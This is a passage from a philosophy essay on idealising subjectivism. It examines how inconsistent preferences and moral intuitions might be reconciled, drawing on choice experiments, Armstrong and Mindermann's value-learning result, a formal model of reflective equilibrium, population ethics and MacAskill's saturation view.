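With these strengths, the first two methods both put New York first. If the 6 and the 3 were swapped, they would disagree. Her preference for Los Angeles over New York would still be the weakest, so the first method would still put New York first. But the net strengths would be +1 for New York, +3 for San Francisco and −4 for Los Angeles, so the second method would put San Francisco first.

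The third method ignores how strong a preference is. A preference can be strong because of habit or vanity, and Francene may reasonably care more about whether she can stand by it. She treats her boyfriend's influence as Betty would treat her wish to impress Beatrice, and New York drops from first place to last. Francene set out only to stop preferring New York to San Francisco, but because of her other two preferences she now prefers San Francisco to New York, which she may never have felt. Those two preferences have origins too. If her love of Los Angeles comes from films she saw as a teenager, and she is strict about where preferences may come from, she could end up with nothing to rank the cities by.

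Even if Francene were fully informed, and knew how strong each preference is, where it came from and what each method would do to it, she would still have to pick a method. The choice hardly matters for a holiday. But someone could have the same pattern of preferences among a career, a marriage and a religious vocation, and an idealising subjectivist would then have to say that what is most valuable for her depends on which method she uses to make them consistent.

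### What people do when they see their inconsistencies

Perhaps Francene could tell us which of her preferences was the mistake. The statistician Leonard Savage did something like this after the economist Maurice Allais tested him at a conference in Paris in 1952. In the standard version of Allais's problem, you first choose between a million dollars for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. You then choose between an 11% chance of a million and a 10% chance of five million. Many people choose the certain million in the first problem and the chance of five million in the second. But the two problems differ only in an 89% chance of a million, which both options in the first problem include and neither option in the second does. Under Savage's own sure-thing principle, you should ignore whatever the options have in common,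 so you should either choose the million both times or the chance of five million both times.

Savage made the inconsistent choices himself. After thinking about it, he changed his answer to the second problem and concluded that he had corrected an error. His choices would have been just as consistent if he had changed his answer to the first instead.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested in 1974 whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 people hypothetical choices of this kind, showed each person an argument for the opposite pattern of choices, and let them choose again. Violating the principle remained the most common response. This was weak evidence, since the sample was small and no money was at stake. But the result was much the same when 147 volunteers at the University of Osnabrück later took a similar test for real money. Sixty of them violated the principle at first, and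 32 of those switched to following it after reading the case for it. Of the 87 who had followed the principle, 33 violated it after reading the case for Allais's pattern, which brought the total number of violators to 61.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, choose which of six rules of consistent choice, including transitivity, they wanted to follow. A person could adopt a rule by having the experimenters use it to choose a lottery for her, or she could choose for herself. She then made choices between lotteries that had led people to break such rules in earlier studies. Afterwards, she saw every case in which she had broken a rule she had adopted, and she could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or leave things as they were. The experimenters also offered the opposite of each rule, such as preferring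 C to A after preferring A to B and B to C, to check that people weren't just agreeing to everything.

People adopted the proper rules about 85% of the time and the opposite ones about 10% of the time. Those who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. When people saw the 468 conflicts between their rules and their choices, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict alone in 37%. They changed their choices more often for transitivity, in 66% of the 41 conflicts, and dropped that rule in only 5%.

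These numbers suggest that people often see their own inconsistencies as mistakes. An idealiser could also argue that people left many of the other conflicts alone because they were tired, which an idealised self wouldn't be. There is some evidence for this. In a version where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

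But the result doesn't hold for every rule. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data rule by rule and allowed for the fact that many of the conflicts came from the same people. They found that people were reliably more willing to revise their choices for a proper rule than for its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second rule means that if you pick A from A, B and C, you also pick A when only A and B are available. They then tested this rule on 451 people in the United States. On average, people who had adopted and broken it corrected 21% of their violations by changing their choices, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. Most of the time, people dropped the rule or left the conflict alone.

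The evidence is weakest for the independence rule, a close relative of Savage's principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it on another 500 people online, who changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts and to fit its nonsensical opposite just as often. People with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule (36% versus 17%), while people with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to doubt that a more reflective self would automatically be more consistent by Savage's standards.

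Bayle and colleagues think the more complicated rules may be hard to apply, so that people don't recognise their violations even when someone points them out. They also suggest that people who break the independence rule may really reject it. The difference matters for an idealised self, who would understand the rule perfectly but might still not accept it. How experimenters present a rule may matter too. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts Nielsen and Rehbeck's method, which introduces the rules in abstract terms, with experiments like the one in Osnabrück. People may find a rule more attractive when they see it as a row of coloured circles than when following it means giving up a particular gamble.

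Becoming consistent can also change what people want overall. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball asked Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, showed them where their choices conflicted and let them reconsider. The new choices were more consistent with almost all of the standard rules, and the students became less averse to risk on average. If they had resolved the same conflicts the other way, they could have ended up more cautious and just as consistent.

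Bayle and colleagues ran into this problem when they designed their own experiment. In the original version, people chose between A and B only once, and the experimenters compared this choice with several choices from sets of three. Someone whose choices conflicted could change the single choice or several of the others, and it was hard to tell which she thought was mistaken. Bayle and colleagues used different lotteries for each test so that each conflict involved only two choices, although she could still change either one.

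### Is there a consistent person underneath?

Economists traditionally worked out what was good for people from what they chose, but they can't do this in the usual way when the choices conflict. Many behavioural economists respond by assuming that people have consistent underlying preferences, and that framing, inattention or weak will distorts their choices. On this view, removing the distortions would reveal what people really want. Both critics and supporters call this approach preference purification.

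Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), think that purifying preferences by removing mistakes in reasoning rests on a strange picture of the mind. This picture treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and they argue that psychology gives us no reason to believe in the inner agent. Suppose a cafeteria customer picks cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. Even with unlimited attention, memory and self-control, and knowing exactly how each would affect her weight, she may still feel more like having whichever she saw first. Her reasoning contains no mistake to remove, and she has no preference between cake and fruit that is independent of where they are.

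A more modest defence of purification is that people make mistakes they themselves recognise, as many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects did, and an economist can correct these without believing in a complete inner agent. This seems right, but it doesn't resolve the case of the customer in the cafeteria. It also matters a great deal who does the correcting. Savage was entitled to call one of his own choices an error, but an economist would need more justification to say the same about Francene's preference for Los Angeles if she had never disowned it.

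Carlsmith would probably agree with much of this criticism. He thinks that people, unlike Clippy, have no slot for their values, so he doesn't need an inner agent. But then he can't recommend one of Francene's three rankings on the ground that it recovers what she wanted all along.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a related result about behaviour. They were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them. They use two functions to describe a person. The reward function R specifies how much she values each action in each situation, and the planner p turns rewards into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. If π is what she would do in every possible situation, then any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π explains her behaviour. Every reward function belongs to some such pair,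 because there is a planner that outputs π whatever R is.

For example, suppose the machine knows everything Francene would ever do with a dealer. It could explain this in at least four ways.

- She likes New York best and Los Angeles least, but she makes a mistake when she compares those two directly.
- She is perfectly rational, and what she values is making exactly the swaps she makes.
- She doesn't value anything, and she swaps tickets by reflex.
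- She wants the exact opposite of what the first explanation attributes to her, and she is systematically terrible at getting what she wants.

The fourth explanation negates both the planner and the reward function. The planner −p does with any reward what p would do with its negative, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. An incompetent Francene with the opposite values therefore behaves just like the ordinary one. Since all four explanations fit everything she would do in any situation, the machine can't choose between them by watching her for longer.

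Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as a scientist normally would, doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and a very short program can turn a description of that behaviour into the second or third explanation, so those two are about as simple as an explanation can be. The fourth is about as simple as the first. The first is the one most people would find reasonable, but it also has to specify when Francene goes wrong and by how much, so it is probably more complicated than the second and third. They argue for this last step informally rather than proving it, and the whole result depends on using a reasonable programming language.

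If the machine asked Francene about her preferences, it would still have to assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind, because her answers are also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as approximately rational and which values a person is likely to have. They compare the result to Hume's point that you can't derive an ought from an is. People make these assumptions about each other and often agree on them, so they would dismiss the possibility that Francene secretly hates holidays. Where people disagree about what counts as a mistake, as with Savage's principle, more data about her behaviour won't settle the question.

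### Do meta-preferences get the last word?

In later work, Stuart Armstrong proposes assumptions that would make inconsistent preferences consistent. He looks for preferences in people's mental models instead of their behaviour. When someone compares two imagined situations, such as being rich and being poor, and finds one better, Armstrong counts this as a partial preference and weights it by its intensity. He would then group similar preferences, extend them to situations the person hasn't imagined, and add them up. He expects the sum to usually be a compromise. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play violent online games.

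At the next stage, meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences they are about. Suppose Francene's embarrassment about her old boyfriend reduces the weight of her preference for New York over San Francisco. If it cuts the weight in half, from 6 to 3, the net strengths are +1 for New York, 0 for San Francisco and −1 for Los Angeles, so New York still comes first. If it cuts the weight by three quarters, to 1.5, the net strengths are −0.5 for New York, +1.5 for San Francisco and −1 for Los Angeles, so San Francisco comes first. Overriding the weakest preference picks the same winner in each case.

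Armstrong doesn't let meta-preferences automatically override other preferences. He thinks a vague wish to live up to some formal standard of behaviour needn't overrule a strong love for a particular person. He also puts meta-preferences in order, so that each one applies only to those below it. Otherwise, someone who wanted her values to be simple might give that wish extra weight because it is simple. Some people will have preferences about how to combine preferences, and Armstrong would combine these by his standard method, even if they explicitly conflict with it.

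A commenter on Armstrong's essay *A theory of human values* questions whether he should construct a utility function from people's basic preferences if they have no meta-preference for doing this. Armstrong's main reason is that utility functions seem to be more stable than other kinds of preference in agents that can modify themselves. He expects human preferences to become fixed before long, and he would rather start with something stable than let unstable preferences drift until they settle. This argument applies to people who will be able to rewrite their own minds, so it gives Francene little reason to be consistent about this year's holiday.

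Carlsmith's more basic objection is that Harriet's wish not to be sadistic is just another desire. A common reply is that people identify with their meta-preferences, so Harriet's disapproval of her sadism expresses who she is, while the sadism is something that happens to her.

But a man who grew up in a strict church may be attracted to other men and wish he weren't. His case has the same structure as Harriet's, and he may identify just as strongly with his disapproval. If meta-preferences always win, his idealised self loses the attraction. Most people who are glad to see Harriet's sadism go would think this a terrible result. Sometimes they can point to a factual mistake, because he disapproves only because of something false he was taught. But his shame could easily outlast the beliefs that produced it. Someone who then sides with Harriet's meta-preference and against his is probably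 relying on the view that cruelty is bad and love is good, which a subjectivist can't use to decide what is valuable for Harriet or for him.

A weaker case for giving meta-preferences some extra weight is that people often form them by noticing how a desire affects the rest of their lives. Harriet may have seen what her sadism does to her friendships, in which case her meta-preference also reflects many of her other desires. How much extra weight it deserves depends on how she formed it, and some meta-preferences have no such history. Giang's wish to be less serious might come from years of noticing what he misses, or from envy of his friend Gail, who seems to get the balance right. Spending more time with Gail to become more like her would be a waste of time by his present values but an improvement by his meta-preference.

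Armstrong's weights handle these cases better than a rule that higher-level preferences always override lower ones, because they allow Harriet's disapproval to count for more than Giang's envy. But someone still has to decide how far disapproval reduces the weight of a desire. Armstrong accepts that his synthesis can be carried out in many ways, and hopes the differences won't matter much as long as every version avoids disasters. He may be right about the disasters, but whether Francene's idealised self prefers New York depends on whether her embarrassment removes half the weight of a preference or three quarters of it, and she may have no view about that.

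## How much weight should intuitions get against simplicity and explanatory power?

Intuitions can conflict just as preferences can. Giovanni, another of Carlsmith's characters, thinks it would be wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit. He also thinks it is permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a child far away, and he sees no morally relevant difference between the two cases. These three judgements can't all be true. Carlsmith supposes that if Giovanni had to give one up, he would decide that there is a difference. Peter Singer, who introduced the drowning child example in 1972, would instead reject the judgement that buying the suit is permissible.

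Giovanni's answer lets him keep both judgements about particular cases. But he then needs a principle to explain why the drowning child has the stronger claim, and he will probably need others for children who are close by but out of sight, or far away but related to him. Singer can cover all these cases with the single principle that you should prevent something very bad if you can do so with little sacrifice. This is simpler and explains more, but it also implies that much of people's spending is wrong. Giovanni's idealised self could end up with either answer, depending on how much he cares about keeping his intuitions compared with theoretical virtues such as simplicity and explanatory power.

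### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

Philosophers usually describe this balancing vaguely, but Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a computer model of it. They represent a topic as a pool of sentences and their negations, and they fix in advance which sentences follow from which. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. She can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but she may accept several sentences that turn out to conflict. Her theory is a consistent set of principles drawn from the same pool, and its content is everything that follows from them, including the principles themselves.

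The model scores her on three aims, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

- Account (A) measures how well her theory fits her commitments. She gets a penalty of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply, and a penalty of 0.3 for each implication of the theory on which she has no opinion. If the penalties add up to D and the pool contains N sentences, not counting negations, then A = 1 − (D/N)².
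- Systematicity (S) measures how much the theory implies with how few principles. If it has p principles and its content includes c sentences, then S = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)². A theory with no principles scores 0.
- Faithfulness (F) measures how close she stays to her initial commitments. If she has dropped or reversed E of them, then F = 1 − (E/N)². New commitments cost her nothing.

Because of the squares, a small misfit lowers the score very little, while a large one lowers it a lot. Her overall score is a weighted sum, Z = αA·A + αS·S + αF·F, where the three weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

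The computer starts with her initial commitments and picks the theory that gives the highest Z for them. It then holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest Z. It alternates between these steps until neither changes anything, choosing at random when options tie. The process always stops, because Z never falls and there are only finitely many combinations. But it can stop below the highest possible Z, because it never changes the theory and the commitments at the same time.

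One of the paper's examples has seven sentences, P, Q, a, b, c, d and e. P implies that a, b and c are true and that d is false. Q implies that c, d and e are true and that b is false. A person starts out believing a, b, c, d and e, which are consistent with each other but don't follow from any single principle. Beisbart and colleagues give a weight of 0.35 to account, 0.55 to systematicity and 0.10 to faithfulness. Their formulas produce these scores.

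| Step | What she does | A | S | F | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopts Q and a as her theory | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.970 |
| 2 | Accepts Q, and rejects P and b | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| 3 | Drops a from her theory | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| 4 | Stops believing a | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

In the first step, for example, her theory contradicts b and implies that Q is true and P is false, though she has no opinion on either. The penalties add up to 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.6, so A = 1 − (1.6/7)² = 0.948. A theory consisting of P and e would have been equally good, and the computer picks between the two theories at random.

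She ends up with a single principle, having reversed one of her five initial judgements and dropped another. She rejects b because Q implies that it is false, but nothing in her final theory conflicts with a. She removes a from the theory to make it simpler, and then stops believing a because the theory no longer implies it. If a were the judgement that promises matter for their own sake, she would have lost it without meeting any argument against it.

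### Changing the weights

Suppose she instead gives systematicity a weight of 0.10 and faithfulness 0.55. The formulas lead her to the same first theory, Q and a, but abandoning b would now lower the weighted sum more than disagreeing with her theory would. She therefore accepts Q and goes on believing b, and the process stops there. She has kept all five of her initial judgements but contradicts herself. Beisbart and colleagues wouldn't call this reflective equilibrium, because they separately require the theory and the commitments to be consistent, which the weighted sum doesn't guarantee.

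Giving faithfulness no weight leads to a worse problem. Any theory with a single principle can then score perfectly on simplicity and internal fit, as long as the person accepts everything that follows from it and nothing else. "Everyone should cause as much pain as possible" would do as well as any other principle. Someone who wants to do without intuitions therefore can't use these criteria to choose a morality. Her starting judgements have to count for something, but it is hard to say how much.

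A toy calculation with invented scores shows the effect of the weights. Suppose a person's reflection could end in one of two states.

- In state X, she keeps every intuition under a messy theory. Account is 0.9, systematicity 0.3 and faithfulness 1.0.
- In state Y, she drops some intuitions for the sake of a simple theory. Account is 1.0, systematicity 0.9 and faithfulness 0.6.

If account has a fixed weight of 0.35 and systematicity has a weight of s, faithfulness has the remaining 0.65 − s. X then scores 0.965 − 0.7s, and Y scores 0.74 + 0.3s.

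| Weight on systematicity | Weight on faithfulness | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.550 | 0.895 | 0.770 |
| 0.225 | 0.425 | 0.8075 | 0.8075 |
| 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.685 | 0.860 |
| 0.550 | 0.100 | 0.580 | 0.905 |

She does better with her intuitions and a messy theory if the weight on systematicity is below 0.225, and better with the simple theory if it is above. Her attitude to simplicity is almost the same at 0.22 as at 0.23, but she ends up with different values. The threshold is 0.4 minus half the weight on account, so raising that weight to 0.5 would lower the threshold to 0.15.

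Even the squares in the formulas affect the result. If each score fell linearly as misfit grew, so that A = 1 − D/N and likewise for the other two, the same amounts of misfit would give X scores of about 0.68, 0.16 and 1.0, and Y scores of 1.0, 0.68 and 0.37. The threshold would rise from 0.225 to about 0.26. A person who gave systematicity a weight of 0.24 would keep all her intuitions under one formula and drop some under the other. It is hard to think of a reason to prefer either formula.

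Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested both kinds of formula, along with versions in which the person can change only one sentence at a time. They combined 36 sets of weights with thousands of randomly generated sets of arguments and starting commitments, giving 576,000 set-ups. The results depended so much on the weights and the number of sentences that Freivogel and Cacean drew no general conclusion about which version works best. Most runs did well at removing contradictions, and all the versions did so more reliably when account had more weight than faithfulness. But only a fairly small share ended in what Beisbart and colleagues call full equilibrium, where the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else.

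In the straight-line versions, the results changed abruptly at the point where account and faithfulness had equal weight. If account had more weight, the theory in the best available states always matched the commitments exactly. If faithfulness had more weight, the person always kept every initial commitment. A tiny change in the weights could therefore determine whether she ever gave up an intuition, though the theory she ended up with could still vary on either side of that point.

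These results come from random arguments among six to nine sentences, so the percentages are weak evidence of how real people would reflect. Freivogel and Cacean mention a reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's paper on the trolley problem that needs 25 sentences. At that size, a computer would have to consider about 850 billion possible sets of commitments every time the person revised her views. The simulations are better evidence that the method is incomplete, because someone told only to bring her principles and judgements into balance hasn't been told enough to get an answer.

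Beisbart and colleagues mention several ways to set the weights. The method itself could specify them, the right weights could vary with the topic, or each person could choose her own. Letting each person choose fits idealising subjectivism best, because on that view no fact about value could make one set of weights correct. But they point out that the method then gives little specific advice and may seem arbitrary. A subjectivist also has to say that what is valuable for a person depends on weights she has never thought about.

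### Ten people, then twenty

Population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, has some of the sharpest conflicts between intuitions and simple theories. Suppose ten people have very good lives, each at a welfare level of 10, where zero is the level at which a life stops being worth living.

1. Add ten people at level 4. Nobody is worse off, and the new people have lives worth living, so this doesn't seem to be a loss.
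2. Bring all twenty people to level 8. The original ten lose 2 each and the others gain 4 each. There is more welfare in total, a higher average and no inequality, so this seems to be an improvement.

Twenty people at 8 therefore seem better than ten at 10. Each time we repeat these two steps, the population doubles and welfare falls by a fifth. After ten rounds there are 10,240 people at about 1.07. After twenty there are more than ten million people at 0.12, with lives barely worth living. If each step made things better, or at least no worse, this huge population must be better than the ten people at 10. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

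Four judgements conflict here: that adding people with worthwhile lives is no loss, that levelling up the total is an improvement, that "better than" is transitive, and that the huge population isn't better than the small one. A person could adopt one of several theories in response.

| Population | Total welfare | Average welfare | Total counted from level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 10 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
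| 10 at 10 and 10 at 4 | 140 | 7 | 40 |
| 20 at 8 | 160 | 8 | 60 |
| 40 at 6.4 | 256 | 6.4 | 56 |
| 10,240 at 1.07 | about 11,000 | 1.07 | about −40,200 |

If she puts a lot of weight on simplicity, she will probably adopt the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more welfare. This one principle explains why both steps look right, and it respects transitivity. She gives up the judgement that the huge population isn't better, and her idealised self thinks 10,240 people at 1.07 are about 110 times as good as ten people at 10.

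But simplicity alone doesn't get her this far, because the average view also has just one principle. On that view, the first step is a mistake, since adding the ten people at 4 lowers the average from 10 to 7. To reject the average view, she needs another intuition. For example, if everyone alive were being tortured, adding people who suffered slightly less would raise the average, but hardly anyone thinks this would improve the world. Carlsmith's character Cindy would switch from the average view to the total view if she learned about implications like these.

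If she puts a lot of weight on her intuitions, she will keep the judgement that the huge population is worse, and will usually give up the idea that adding people with worthwhile lives is never a loss. She might count each person's welfare relative to a critical level, such as 5. Twenty people at 8 are then still better than ten at 10, but a further round makes things worse, and the population of 10,240 is far worse still.

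But this theory implies that adding ten people at 4, whose lives are worth living, is worse than adding one person at −4, whose life is not. The ten reduce the total by 10, and the one reduces it by only 9. Someone who changed her theory to avoid a repugnant implication is unlikely to accept this one. She could make an exception for lives below zero, but then she would have to say how bad those lives are compared with lives between 0 and 5. Each change keeps one more intuition but makes the theory slightly more complicated.

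Any consistent theory must reject at least one of the four judgements, and the total view rejects exactly one. If the person only counts how many of the four she keeps, no consistent theory does better than the total view. She has an intuitive reason to reject it only if she feels more strongly about the huge population than about adding people, or if the total view conflicts with many of her other intuitions. Beisbart and colleagues left the strength of commitments out of their model to keep it manageable, though they think it would be easy to add. Including it would make a great difference for population ethics.

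### Do intuitions deserve any credibility?

Some philosophers would say her revulsion at the huge population shouldn't count at all. John Rawls thought some considered judgements, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, could serve as provisional fixed points. We are more confident of them than of any theory of justice, so a theory that conflicts with them is probably wrong, although we could in principle revise them too.

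Richard Brandt objected that making beliefs coherent does nothing to justify them unless some of them were credible to begin with, since a story can be perfectly coherent and still be fiction. R. M. Hare thought that intuitions mostly reflect people's upbringing. He considered them useful in everyday life, when there is no time to think, but not for deciding between moral theories, because people are supposed to use those theories to assess the upbringing as well. Singer suggested in 1974 that many of our judgements come from discarded religious systems, warped views of sex, or customs that once helped a group to survive. He preferred to look for fundamental principles that seem undeniable in themselves.

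Norman Daniels replied to this demand for credentials by comparing moral judgements with observations. We can now explain why eyesight is generally reliable, but people had to trust their eyes long before anyone could explain why. It may be too early to demand a similar explanation for moral judgements. He also thought that the background theories in wide reflective equilibrium should have some support of their own, so that they really test a person's moral opinions.

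The comparison is only partly convincing. People who disagree about what they see can usually look again, and their observations mostly come to agree. Moral judgements haven't converged in this way. But Singer's alternative has a similar weakness. A principle that seems undeniable is also an intuition, so he needs to explain why it deserves more trust than the intuitions he rejects.

Michael Huemer is a realist who thinks intuitions are the only way to learn moral truths, but he doesn't trust them all equally. Emotion, culture and evolution can easily distort our reactions to particular cases, but they are less likely to have affected abstract, formal intuitions, such as the intuition that "better than" is transitive. He therefore accepts the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy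 people. He does so partly because people are bad at imagining very large numbers, which is a good reason to be careful with intuitions about very large populations. But abstract intuitions can be wrong too. It seemed obvious to mathematicians that every property defines a set until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from it.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath object to the whole method of reflective equilibrium. A man who calmly and confidently judges that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random could carry out every step perfectly and still believe this at the end. The method can therefore lead to absurd results if it starts from whatever a person confidently believes. It could instead start only from reasonable judgements, but then the important question of which judgements are reasonable has to be settled some other way before the method begins.

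The formal model has the same feature. Beisbart and colleagues prove that every state with the highest possible score can be reached from at least one set of initial commitments. So if a grotesque moral theory is coherent and systematic, someone who started with certain grotesque opinions could reach it.

Brandt and Singer ask whether intuitions are reliable guides to what is right, but an idealising subjectivist doesn't think there is an independent truth for them to be reliable about. Her intuitions are part of the material from which the procedure constructs her values, so she can give them weight without believing they are reliable. She can listen to Singer's history of where they came from and reply that she still cares about these things. The history would matter if she disowned her concern for them, as Betty would disown her wish to impress Beatrice.

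But this makes it harder for the subjectivist to criticise Kelly and McGrath's killer, because she can't say, as a realist can, that he started from a false belief. If his view survives idealisation, she has to treat him like Carlsmith's coherent person who wants to maximise suffering. She can still say that he is dangerous and that she has every reason to stop him.

### Why care about simplicity if there is no moral truth?

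Simplicity needs a defence too. The standard one is that simple theories are more likely to be true, and if they are, scientists may have good reason to prefer them. But as Carlsmith notes, a subjectivist's idealisation procedure has no independent truth to track, so it isn't clear why a person should give up an intuition she cares about to make her values simpler.

In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Zhao challenges philosophers who sacrifice intuitions for theoretical virtues such as simplicity. He first explains why simplicity can be evidence of truth. Suppose two students hand in exactly the same essay. Two people working alone are very unlikely to write the same essay, so the simpler explanation, that they wrote it together, is much more probable unless there was a very strong reason to rule it out beforehand.

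He then gives a parallel argument for ethics. Suppose we judge that ten kinds of act are wrong, including injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return kindness. If each kind has its own separate moral status, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of wrong and permissible acts, and only one fits our judgements. Suppose instead that a single feature, such as causing suffering, makes acts wrong, and that there are twenty candidate features. Then there are only twenty possible patterns. If one of these fits our judgements, those judgements are about 51 times as likely on the single-feature hypothesis. We should then prefer that hypothesis unless we began by thinking separate duties more than 51 times as plausible. Since our judgements may be mistaken, we could still prefer it if the single feature failed to fit one or two of them.

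One problem with this argument is that it treats separate duties like coin tosses. W. D. Ross, who believed in several basic duties, could reply that he never thought injuring people was as likely to be permissible as not. If so, the single principle has a much smaller advantage. Zhao allows for such disagreements, because he thinks that how far a realist should revise her intuitions depends on how plausible she found complex theories to begin with and how much she trusts her judgements. Ross trusted his, and wrote that "loyalty to the facts is worth more than a symmetrical architectonic". Huemer is a realist and happy to revise many intuitions, but he doubts that the scientific reasons for preferring simple theories apply in philosophy at all.

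Zhao concludes that people who reject moral truth may have no justification for sacrificing intuitions to simplicity. But he uses "realism" broadly, to include views on which moral truths depend on people's attitudes. An idealising subjectivist believes there are truths about what her idealised self would want, so under this broad definition she could try to use the realist's argument.

The argument would help her less than she might hope, because it makes a simple theory probable only if there is a decent chance that one simple thing explains all the data. If people's values start out as the tangle that Carlsmith describes, we wouldn't expect them to follow from one principle. The argument might also help someone predict what Giovanni's idealised self will conclude, but that self can't use it to decide how much weight to give simplicity, because the conclusion he would be predicting depends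 on the weight he chooses.

Zhao also argues that the most natural antirealist defences of simplicity fail. The best reply is probably to ask what the person herself cares about, instead of looking for a reason that applies to everybody. Giovanni may hate the thought that he treats two children differently for no reason he can name. If he writes down the difference as "this one would make me feel guilty", he may find that he can't endorse it. His own attitudes then give him a reason to prefer Singer's principle, and that reason doesn't depend on simple theories being true. Simple principles can also guide him in cases he has no intuitions about, and they make it harder to invent an exception whenever it suits him.

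This reply supports a more limited kind of simplicity. It gives Giovanni a reason to remove distinctions he can't defend, but no reason to reduce six principles to one if each of the six reflects something he cares about. Someone who values friendship, honesty and knowledge for their own sake isn't arbitrary when she refuses to reduce them to pleasure. People also differ in how much they mind an unexplained distinction. Giovanni might prefer living with one to feeling guilty about every suit. If so, simplicity should have less weight in his idealisation than in Singer's.

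### MacAskill's saturation view

In *The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft developed with Christian Tarsney, William MacAskill is unusually open about how he fitted a theory to his intuitions. He says there are fairly strong arguments for the total view, but he finds several of its implications very hard to accept. One is a worse version of the repugnant conclusion, in which the huge population also includes any number of people in agony. Another is fanaticism, which means giving up a guaranteed wonderful outcome for a tiny chance of a sufficiently better one. The total view also runs into trouble with infinite populations, and it implies that we should use a fixed stock of resources to make copy after copy of whichever life produces the most welfare.

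MacAskill compares two worlds to show what is wrong with the copies. In Variety, a vast number of people lead excellent and very different lives. In Homogeneity, the same number of people all lead exact copies of the best life in Variety. He thinks Variety is better, but two popular principles imply the opposite. Raising everyone in Variety to the welfare level of the best-off person would be better for almost everyone and worse for nobody, so it is an improvement by the Pareto principle. The resulting world has the same number of people at the same welfare level as Homogeneity, so the two are equally good by the principle of anonymity, and Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

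MacAskill keeps the intuition that variety is valuable and rejects both principles in their general form, though many people would take this as proof that their liking for variety was a mistake. He proposes that the value of a world depends on how widely its welfare is spread across possible kinds of experience. A good experience adds less value the more welfare the world already contains from similar experiences.

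His simplified version has nine cells in a square. The eight outer cells are for experiences that are clearly good or bad, and the middle one is for experiences that are barely either. A clearly good experience spreads its welfare evenly over its own cell and the neighbouring ones, while a barely good one adds welfare only to the middle cell. A cell that receives x units of positive welfare has a value of x/(x + 1), so one unit gives 0.5, three units give 0.75, and no amount gives 1. Endless copies of one experience can reach at most six cells, so such a world is always worth less than 6, while a varied world can get close to 9. A world of barely good experiences is worth less than 1, however many it contains.

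This is how MacAskill avoids the repugnant conclusion. He still accepts that adding good lives and levelling up are improvements, as long as the kinds of experience in the world stay the same. But moving from a world of varied and wonderful experiences to one of barely good experiences means losing the wonderful kinds, so the series of improvements ends before it reaches the huge population.

The full theory has many adjustable parts: how similar two experiences are, how far each one's light spreads, how quickly an area fills up and how much value it can hold. MacAskill says that for now we should treat these "just as mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want" (an axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better). He needs to assume, for instance, that barely good experiences can light up only a limited part of the landscape. One of his reasons is that this fits our considered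 judgements, including that the repugnant conclusion is repugnant. A more independent reason is that some kinds of experience, such as creative insight, don't seem to come in barely good versions.

It is hard to say whether MacAskill's theory is simple. One formula deals with four problems that philosophers usually treat separately, which gives it real explanatory power. In the model of Beisbart and colleagues, a theory with one principle gets the highest score for systematicity, however long the principle is. They admit that simplicity should also depend on how complicated each principle is, and suggest leaving very complicated ones out of the pool. But then someone has to decide whether MacAskill's formula is too complicated to include. If it isn't, he can keep most of his intuitions without making the theory less simple by the model's measure, and the weights hardly matter.

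Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises him for this sort of fitting. The critics argue that if a theorist draws the map and adjusts it to his own intuitions, the function will give the results he wants. They also think he is wrong about why variety matters. Following John Stuart Mill, they value it because people find out what is worth wanting by trying different ways of life. Nobody can put a value on all possible experiences in advance, since the people who would discover their value haven't lived yet.

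They are right that MacAskill can't use the theory's agreement with his intuitions as independent evidence for it, because he designed it to match them. But the function doesn't give him everything he wants. If he lets suffering saturate in the same way as happiness, then in a universe that already contains enough suffering, creating a vast number of suffering lives along with one barely good life could be an improvement. If he lets suffering add up without limit, the theory becomes fanatical again. MacAskill calls the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view. He found this problem because he had written down a formula. Someone who relied on separate intuitions about happy and miserable worlds might never have noticed that those intuitions conflict.

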